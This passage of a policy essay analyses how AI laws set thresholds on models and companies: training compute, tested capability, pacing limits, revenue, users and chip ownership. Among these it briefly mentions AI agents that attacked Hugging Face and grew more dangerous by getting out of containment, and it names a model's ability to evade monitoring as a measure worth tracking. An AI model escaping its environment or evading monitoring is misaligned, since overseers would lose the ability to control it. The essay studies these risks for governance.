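People would still own shares and have votes, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these legal rights would keep their force for long once nobody needed the people who held them. Critics can cite Norway, whose government has earned enormous sums from oil and continues to answer to voters. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found the oil, and its government still needed Norwegians to staff the ministries and the army. No state has yet been able to do without people, so there is little historical evidence either way.

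If AI systems served their users faithfully, their warnings about the danger and their help with organising would be useful, but would not by themselves remove the competition. A company that understood the problem perfectly could still go bankrupt if it were the only one to keep its human staff. People would need an agreement that bound the others too, and they would have to reach it while governments and companies still depended on them.

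Different measures of power can give different answers about whether this loss has occurred. Suppose a rich state no longer needs its citizens but treats them generously and gives each of them an excellent AI assistant. The citizens' goal-attainment power may be higher than ever, because they can reach more of the goals they might have. By Emerson's measure, they have lost nearly all their power over the state. They could also guarantee less for themselves if the state's policy turned against them, although they may not notice this while it remains generous.

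## Legal thresholds on the model: training compute and tested capability

Citizens in such a state would need a warning that did not depend on how well the state was treating them. The warning several legislatures have chosen is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI model.

### Two lines, ten times apart

Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model poses "systemic risk" if it has *high-impact capabilities*, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because that is hard to judge directly, Article 51 presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. If the argument fails, the developer must test the model, reduce the risks it poses, secure it against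 theft and report serious incidents.

The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII. Some criteria concern inputs, such as the model's size, the amount of training data and the compute used. Others concern what the model can do, including its benchmark results, its autonomy and the tools it can use. The criteria also include how many businesses and people use the model.

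A model can stop meeting the definition without changing, because other models improve and it is no longer among the most advanced. The presumption would still apply, because the model's training compute remains above the 10^25 threshold. The Act lets the Commission change that threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

California and New York set their thresholds ten times higher. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with large revenues. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether to update the definition.

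New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, also required that a model's computing cost more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended Act keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the $100 million test, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators also passed a frontier model bill in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

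Ten thousand chips that each complete 400 trillion useful operations a second would reach 10^25 operations in 29 days and 10^26 in about 290. An official who knows how many chips a developer has, and for how long, can therefore estimate before training ends whether a model will cross a threshold.

### When a resource stops tracking ability

Training compute does not depend on who holds the finished model. If another company buys the model, the number of operations used to train it stays the same, regardless of the buyer's goals or competence. The number also doesn't reflect the developer's skill. Two teams that each use 2 × 10^26 operations exceed the threshold by the same amount, even if one builds a much better model.

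Compute belongs to what Dahl called the base of power, so it can stand in for power only while resources and ability rise together. Better training methods loosen that connection, because they let a developer get the same ability from fewer operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability needs 10^26 operations today, then after *t* years it needs:

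10^26 / 6^t

After two years that is 10^26 / 36, or about 2.8 × 10^24. Such estimates are uncertain, so the table also gives the figure for a slower rate.

| Years later | Operations needed if efficiency improves sixfold a year | Operations needed if it improves threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^24 |

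At the faster rate, the compute needed to train a model with that capability falls below California's threshold at once and below Europe's after about 15 months. At the slower rate, it falls below Europe's after about 25 months.

The same arithmetic means that models trained just under the threshold keep getting more capable. In two years, a developer who stops at 10^26 operations could build a model that would take 3.6 × 10^27 with today's methods. A legislature worried about a dangerous ability would have to lower its threshold sixfold every year, and would soon be regulating small companies. A legislature that wants to cover only the few leading developers might have to raise its threshold instead, if their training runs keep growing.

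Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Individually, those models are not frontier models under California's definition. Anthropic may still be a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough and Kaplan says only that most were below it.

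*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it covers roughly the same computation that California counts. The post is pessimistic about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Some proposed agreements assume that researchers could safely publish better algorithms because only monitored clusters would be big enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 operations, unmonitored clusters may soon be big enough too.

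Kaplan's article was a reply to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published figures for *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures beside a capability index that combines many tests.

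| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text best but scored below both o1 and o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, with scores of 130, 133 and 140. So how well a model predicts text after pretraining is a poor guide to the finished model's ability. This is weaker evidence against the legal thresholds, which count operations from both pretraining and later training, but it shows that the same pretraining can lead to very different abilities.

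### The case for counting anyway

Compute still does well on two of the criteria for a legal threshold. Officials can estimate it before anyone has used the model, and it means the same thing at every company. A developer also cannot lower it by making the model do badly on a test. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, even though algorithms have driven most of the recent progress.

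A compute threshold also spares developers who pose little risk. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes time and expertise, and a university laboratory that uses a thousandth of the compute of a leading company should not have to do it. At present, very few exempt models are likely to be dangerous, though this becomes less true as training methods improve.

In a first filter, wrongly including a model matters less than wrongly leaving one out, because the next test can release a model included by mistake but is never applied to one left out. This favours Europe's lower threshold, together with the developer's right to contest the presumption and the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold. The power to designate is harder to use than it looks, because someone has to notice the model and show what it can do without the help of the presumption.

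Developers may also try to avoid a threshold based on the number of training operations. One way is *distillation*, in which a small model learns from a large model's answers and gains much of its ability at low cost. New York's original bill addressed this by covering any model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

### Testing what a model can do

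An alternative to measuring training compute is to measure ability directly, as some developers already do in their safety frameworks. These documents set out how a company will test its models and respond to the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the companies name in advance certain abilities that would create intolerable risk without safeguards. One example is helping people with only basic technical training to make and use a biological or chemical weapon.

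One way to test for this is to have novices attempt a simulated version of the key steps, some with the model and some without it. If 10 percent succeed without it and 35 percent with it, the model adds 25 percentage points. This difference is Dahl's M, with the model's help as the act and the novice's success as the response. Expert chemists, though, might gain almost nothing from the same model. If a good manual appeared online and raised the success rate without the model to 30 percent, the model's measured effect could shrink to 5 points even though the model had not changed.

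Each company chooses its own list of abilities and decides how much risk is intolerable, so two companies could treat equally able models differently. A legislature could impose one list, but it would need to decide which abilities matter.

Ho and colleagues try to avoid a separate threshold for every ability by putting all models on one scale. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assume that:

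expected score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. With α = 1, a model one unit more capable should score 73 percent. The formula was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

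A single number summarises a model's capability surprisingly well, but it hides specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that uses images to test geography. If one model is better at code and another at images, neither can do everything the other can, so their ranking depends on the mix of benchmarks. A law that used this scale would weight abilities according to which benchmarks researchers happened to have built.

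### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to show how a model's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

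Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update, that the best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. They estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

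The second half of the update's title, "are getting harder to measure", matters just as much to a regulator. Timing people on a 27-hour task takes more than three working days for each attempt, and a useful set of tasks needs to contain many that models still fail. Ordinary benchmarks also stop being useful once models fail few of their questions. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, rose from 43.9 percent for GPT-3 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the test's questions contain errors, so a model could hardly score above 93 percent, or reach a legal threshold set at 95 percent, without cheating.

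Tasks with checkable answers also leave out much of what researchers do. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models also judged philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on tasks that are hard to score. But if a law set a threshold such as 40 hours on checkable tasks, officials would learn little from the test about whether a model could choose a promising line of research.

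A model's horizon also depends on the required success rate, and is shorter at 80 percent than at 50 percent. A 50 percent success rate may be enough for someone who can easily try again, but far too low for someone who gets only one attempt.

Test results also depend on the testers' skill. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* makes separate forecasts for models with little preparation and for models with carefully chosen prompts, tools and supporting software. Careful preparation raises scores without further training. Officials who test with little preparation would underestimate what a determined user could do with the model, and a company that wanted to stay below a threshold would have an incentive to test that way. A capability threshold therefore has to specify how much effort testers must put into preparing the model.

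### Limits on the speed of growth

A capability threshold applies to the level a model has reached. Since the summer of 2026, some people in the industry and in Congress have focused on how fast that level rises. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines *pacing* as moderating when developers build AI systems above a chosen capability level.

The SAFE AI Act would write this into US law. Its sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026) and draft text on 2 December (Targeted News Service). The draft would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require a company to set and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limits on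 what goes into developing its models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) concludes that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

A limit on percentage growth in capability needs a scale with a natural zero. Ho and colleagues' scale has none, so they set zero at the difficulty of one benchmark. GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, a rise of 27 percent. If they had set zero two units lower, the scores would have been 4.09 and 4.65, a rise of 14 percent. A rule that allowed 20 percent growth would forbid this step on the first scale and permit it on the second. Lawmakers could avoid this problem by measuring growth against the difference between two fixed models. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, differ by 1.05 units, and the frontier was rising by 0.55 units a year, or about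 half that difference. Time horizons are better suited to percentage limits because time has a natural zero, so a doubling has a fixed meaning, at least while the tasks stay the same.

Even with a good scale, the rate of progress may be too uncertain for officials to enforce a cap on it. In October 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the finding as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the law had capped growth at twice the earlier rate, officials could not have told whether the company was complying. The baseline also matters. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, so measuring the same progress against a 2023 baseline would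 show a much larger speed-up.

Outsiders would also struggle to check the finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a company challenging a penalty in court would presumably want to see the evidence behind it.

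Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measures, and not pass each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but objects to relying on loss. According to oaoage, a company could shift its measured loss by changing its training mix or the format of the evaluation, and a cap on loss might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Each company also measures loss with its own code, so only the trends are comparable. Kaplan prefers a set of measures that includes overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

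The SAFE draft's other option, limiting inputs, avoids measuring capability. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose that companies log what every chip is doing and move computing away from research on capabilities. In their example, pacing cuts that research from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent. They think determined companies could cheat a basic version of the scheme, but that further checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. Efficiency gains would weaken this limit too. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, a company could make up for the cut in about eight months, though the cut would probably slow the research that produces those gains.

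A third approach is to make companies wait before they use a new frontier model to help build the next one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes this delay among its principles for AI legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. Officials could enforce the delay without measuring capability growth, but they would need to know what each company was using its models for.

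As of early December 2026, the SAFE AI Act is only a discussion draft. Two rival proposals would also let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws. An earlier federal draft could have displaced three states' laws on frontier developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

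Most of the SAFE draft would take effect only after 18 months, though Hashim and colleagues note that the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. If growth continued at the pace METR measured, a 27-hour horizon would double five times in those 18 months. It would reach 864 hours, or more than 21 weeks of full-time work, before the government could limit the rate of growth.

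### The same score in different hands

Suppose a thief copies a leading model and can afford to run ten copies of it, while the developer can run a million. The training compute and test scores are the same for both, but the developer can do far more with the model. Tests measure what Morriss calls ability, not what he calls ableness, which depends on the conditions in which somebody uses the model.

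One of those conditions is access, since a model that can find flaws in software is a smaller threat in a sealed test environment than on a network with valid passwords. Getting out was enough to make the agents that attacked Hugging Face more dangerous, even without any gain in capability. Annex XIII lets the Commission consider a model's tools, but a customer can change those tools after the assessment by connecting the model to an email account or a bank.

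The number of copies can matter more than a modest difference in skill. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of breaking into a system on each attempt, and that attempts are independent. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent, and with 500 it is over 99 percent. The real gain would be smaller, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. But a threshold of 50 percent success on a single attempt would miss this model, and whether it is dangerous would depend on how many chips its user could afford.

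Neither kind of threshold depends on who directs the model. That is an advantage if the aim is to treat all developers alike, and it spares officials from judging anyone's motives. It also means that a model's training compute and tested capability count the same whether a hospital or an army planning a coup directs it, and whether or not a board can overrule the person giving the instructions.

Some of what thresholds on the model miss could be measured at the company. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI systems do on their own, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Two companies with identical models could get very different results on these measures. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check its figures from inside the company, with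 access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Without a law requiring it, a rival could decline to do the same.

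## Legal thresholds on the company: size, users and dependence

A law can partly account for who has a model by regulating the company that develops it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose this for the most advanced AI. Their sample law covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year or plans to do so in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

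### Risks outside the model

Many of the dangers that Ball and Ramakrishnan describe come from how a developer operates. A company might let a foreign state steal a secret training method, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that should prevent such failures. A rule about a model's properties would address none of these. Models can also be more dangerous together than apart. For example, a skilled AI agent might know nothing about biological weapons but work alongside a much weaker model in the same company that knows a lot.

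A law that regulates the company also doesn't have to define a "new model". Developers constantly retrain and combine their models, so a law that requires a safety report on every new one must specify how much change makes a model new. Ball and Ramakrishnan instead propose that covered companies report at regular intervals, and before any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability. They also warn that if a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities.

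They compare AI companies to banks rather than drug makers. A drug does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, so American regulators deal with drugs one at a time. A failure inside a bank can make a safe product suddenly risky, so many financial rules apply to the whole institution. AI developers seem closer to banks because they keep changing their models and safeguards after release.

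Officials can apply the $1 billion test without knowing a company's goals or how good its researchers are. The test treats a company that wastes $2 billion the same as one that spends it well. Spending, like training compute, is part of the base of power, but it belongs to the company and does not transfer with a model when the model changes owners.

### Small developers and models that change hands

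*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote for Governor Gavin Newsom, advises against general thresholds on the developer. Its main example is DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models became hugely influential. Even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by number of employees. A threshold on total size could also cover a giant company in another industry that was only experimenting with AI.

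Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids the last problem because it counts only spending on AI, but it could still miss a company like DeepSeek. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems whose performance on a broad set of tests is no more than a year behind the best. This definition would include a small developer with an excellent model, but officials would again have to measure capability.

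Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities might spread to many companies behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, and think the leading developers would need special rules even then. This seems right, but it means a spending threshold works best while few companies can build dangerous models.

Open-weight models widen the gap. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers adjusted during training), anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model. A spending threshold may cover the publisher but not the people who download the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) considers placing duties, such as testing for new dangerous capabilities, on those who modify other developers' models. Policymakers would then need criteria to exclude the great majority of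 modifiers, whose changes add little risk.

A sale can have the same effect. Suppose a developer that spends $2 billion a year goes bankrupt, and a company that spends $50 million buys its best model. The model can do everything it could before, but its new owner is below the threshold.

### California's two tests

California's SB 53 sets thresholds for both the model and the company. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model above the compute threshold and that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

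| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| No model above 10^26 operations | None |
| A model above 10^26 operations, revenue of $500 million or less | Publish a basic report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| A model above 10^26 operations, revenue over $500 million | The same, and also publish and follow a safety framework, publish summaries of risk assessments, and send the state summaries of risks from internal use |

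Legislators first set the revenue figure at $100 million. They raised it in response to opponents, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

The compute test excludes large companies that have never trained a frontier model, and the revenue test spares small companies the heaviest duties. But the two tests together do not solve the DeepSeek problem. The legislature concedes in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need another law.

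Appenzeller and Perault (2025), in *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, argue that revenue is the better test. They write for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that backs start-ups and would benefit if they were exempted. Their best argument is that a model's cost is hard to determine. DeepSeek made one of its models by fine-tuning Meta's Llama on examples of reasoning from its own larger model. Appenzeller and Perault estimate that the final training run cost under $1,000, but that including all the related research at both companies would bring the figure close to $1 billion.

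Revenue is a sensible guide to which developers can afford lawyers and auditors, but a worse guide to which could do harm, because a laboratory could raise $5 billion from investors, build an outstanding model and sell nothing. Revenue also depends on the developer's goals. A developer that gives its model away may earn very little from it, but if a profit-seeking owner took over and started charging, the company could cross the threshold with the same staff and model.

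Under SB 53, if a conglomerate buys a small frontier developer, the conglomerate's revenue counts towards the threshold and the developer takes on the full set of duties. If the conglomerate buys only the model, it may have no duties under the law, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough computing power in training.

### Europe's gatekeepers

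The European Union's Digital Markets Act regulates online platforms that other businesses need to reach their customers. Article 3 presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets three conditions:

- **Money:** it had a turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states.
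- **Users:** the service has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU.
- **Duration:** it has had that many users in each of the last three financial years.

The Act applies only to the kinds of service it lists, such as search engines, app stores, operating systems and cloud computing. A company can argue that it is an exception. In 2023 the European Commission accepted such arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser, although all three met the user threshold.

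ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had too little European turnover to meet the threshold but a high enough market value. It argued that this value came mostly from its business in China, but the Commission rejected its arguments. In July 2024 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision, reasoning that the company's value, together with TikTok's many European users, reflected its financial strength and its potential to make money from those users.

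None of the three conditions refers to a company's goals, but market value depends on what investors think those goals are and how well they expect the company to perform. If a new chief executive announced that profit no longer mattered, the share price would probably collapse, but the number of users would change only if the new policy drove people away.

Apple tried to reduce its user counts by telling the Commission that Safari was three browsers, one each for the iPhone, the iPad and the Mac, and that only the iPhone version was large enough to meet the thresholds. The Commission treated them as one browser. The Act forbids companies to split up services to get below the thresholds, and the Commission can also designate a service that has too few users. In 2024 it designated the iPad's operating system, which had fewer than 45 million users but eleven times the required number of business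 users, judging that both groups were locked in.

This power to designate services that fall below the thresholds matters for AI because user counts can understate a cloud company's importance. Millions of people may rely on a website that runs on Amazon's computers without being Amazon's customers. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into whether to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers even though they did not meet the thresholds.

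### Scoring a bank

Bank regulators measure dependence more directly. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* describes an international method for identifying banks whose failure would do the most damage worldwide. For each indicator, such as the value of payments a bank processes, the score is the bank's share of the total for a sample of large banks:

indicator score = 10,000 × bank's amount / total for all banks in the sample

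A bank with 3 percent of the total scores 300. The indicators fall into five categories, and a bank's overall score is the average of its five category scores. A bank with an overall score above 130 must be able to absorb larger losses than other banks. The table shows the scores of two invented banks.

| Category | What it includes | Large lender | Payments specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 300 | 100 |
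| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities abroad | 100 | 100 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets and debts within the financial system; securities issued | 150 | 100 |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting and trading | 40 | 400 |
| Complexity | Derivatives, hard-to-value assets and securities for trading or sale | 35 | 50 |
| **Overall score** | Average of the five | **125** | **150** |

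The specialist is a third of the lender's size but is over the threshold because other institutions would struggle to replace it. It scores 400 points for substitutability by holding 6 percent of clients' assets and processing 6 percent of payments. Each of those indicators makes up a third of the category, and the specialist does no underwriting or trading.

The Committee limits how much this kind of dependence can add to a bank's score. In 2013 it found that substitutability was affecting some banks' scores more than it had intended, so it capped the category at 500. The category can now add at most 100 to the overall score, which is not enough to cross the threshold. A bank with 7 percent of total exposures would cross it by scoring 140 for size alone. Supervisors can add a bank that scores below the threshold, but the Committee expects them to override the scores only rarely.

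Because the scores are shares, they also depend on other banks. If a rival with 10 percent of every total closed and nobody took over its business, the large lender's score would rise from 125 to about 139 (125/0.9), which is over the threshold.

The Committee measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. A bank can't easily threaten to collapse, but it benefits if everyone expects the government to rescue it. Lenders who count on a rescue have less reason to worry about the risks the bank takes. Abizadeh's factory owner similarly benefits from other people's expectations.

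Banks adjust their activities to stay below the threshold. The Basel Committee calculates the scores from financial year-end figures, which banks supply and national authorities check. Markus Behn and colleagues found in *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (2022) that important banks cut back several activities at the end of the year, and that those with more to gain cut back more. For example, a bank that held 3 percent of the derivatives in the sample could lower its score by about 10 points by halving them in December, even if it bought them back in January. In 2024 the Committee proposed using averages over the year instead.

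### Resources, reach and dependence

The indicators in these laws and proposals measure three things. *Resources* are what a company can draw on. *Reach* is how many people or places its activities affect. *Dependence*, in Emerson's sense, combines need with a lack of alternatives.

| Rule or proposal | Resources | Reach | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion spending trigger | Spending on AI | – | – |
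| SB 53 | Revenue, training compute | – | – |
| Digital Markets Act | Turnover, market value | Users, business users, number of countries | Considered case by case |
| Bank scores | Size | Cross-border activity | Interconnectedness, substitutability |

(Complexity fits none of the columns well, since it mainly shows how hard a failed bank would be to wind up.)

It is easy to mistake the number of users a company has for how much they depend on it. A cloud provider's 200 customers, who would need a year to leave, may depend on it more than a chatbot's 50 million users, who could switch to a rival in a minute. Even the Basel scores only approximate dependence, because they use a bank's market share as a proxy for a lack of alternatives. A bank that handles 6 percent of the world's payments might be easy to replace in one country and impossible to replace in another.

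None of the thresholds for AI developers in the table measures dependence or reach. The EU's AI Act comes closer, because one of its criteria for designating a model is having at least 10,000 registered business users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that nobody can count a model's users until it is released, and by then it is too late to impose rules on how the developer trains it. The report also warns against letting companies decide whether a law covers them. When New York did this with an earlier AI law, many companies did nothing to comply.

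### Who has the chips

Researchers have begun to measure concentration in AI by who owns the computing hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google holds about a quarter of the capacity chipmakers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. Epoch AI converts each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, based on advertised speeds, so the figures only roughly reflect what the chips can do in practice.

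The companies that train the leading models often do not own the chips they use to train them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five developers were using at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Capacity used, in millions of H100s | 90 percent range | Main source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Parent company |
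| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Parent company |

A threshold on the chips a company owns would therefore miss OpenAI, which is probably the largest user. Setting the threshold on use instead would cover OpenAI, but officials would need better data than outsiders have. For example, they could not tell from these estimates whether Google DeepMind was above or below a threshold of 1.5 million.

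The five developers together do not use most of the world's AI computing capacity, but according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)*, their share could grow a great deal within a few years. The owners' share and the users' share could then both rise, making two small groups of companies more dependent on each other.

### Where one company ends

All these measures require us to know which chips, users and revenues belong to which company. Cloud contracts make this hard. Customers can use Anthropic's and OpenAI's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and it is unclear whether to count that computing as the developer's or the cloud company's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that this decision could change the developers' totals by 10 to 25 percent. If we counted all the chips that Microsoft used to run OpenAI's models, OpenAI's total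 could rise from 1.74 million to about 2.2 million, which would cross a threshold of 2 million.

Accounting rules can matter even more for a revenue test. When customers buy Anthropic's models through a cloud company, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense. Before 2026, OpenAI recorded only its own 20 percent share of such sales by Microsoft. Suppose a developer's only income was a 20 percent share of $1 billion in sales through a cloud company. It would report revenue of $1 billion under Anthropic's method and $200 million under OpenAI's earlier method, and would exceed California's threshold only under Anthropic's.

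A company might also split its research spending among several subsidiaries to stay under a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are at the frontier that the split would be obvious. SB 53 counts companies as affiliates if one controls the other or the same person controls both, and the Basel Committee scores the whole banking group.

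Tests of control work for subsidiaries but less well for partners. Google owns part of Anthropic, rents computing capacity to it and competes with it through Google DeepMind. A test of control would treat them as two companies, since Google does not run Anthropic. But Google could seriously harm Anthropic by refusing to renew its contracts.

The choice can change a measure of concentration considerably. Competition authorities often use the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, which adds up the squares of the companies' shares:

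index = share₁² + share₂² + … + shareₙ²

The measure equals 1 if one company has everything and 0.2 if five companies have equal shares. For the capacity in the table above, it is about 0.22. If we counted Google DeepMind and Anthropic as one holder, it would be about 0.32, even though neither company had gained or lost any chips.

Shareholders create a similar problem. Large investment funds own shares in many competing technology companies, and may gain little when one takes business from another. If each fund owns only a few percent of each company, no test of control will treat the companies as linked, even if having the same shareholders makes them compete less.

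Other companies have influence without developing or owning a leading model. CERRE (2025), a European research centre on regulation, points out that the AI Act assumes a fairly simple chain from a model's developer to its user. But products often combine several companies' models, and platforms that host many models have become important intermediaries. If a platform with no model of its own stopped offering a popular one, thousands of businesses might have to rewrite their software.

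Where to draw the boundary depends on which ability a law is meant to limit. If legislators care about who can train the next powerful model, they should count rented chips towards the developer that uses them. If they care about who can stop a developer's work, they should count the same chips towards the cloud company. A law could do both, as long as it keeps the two totals separate.
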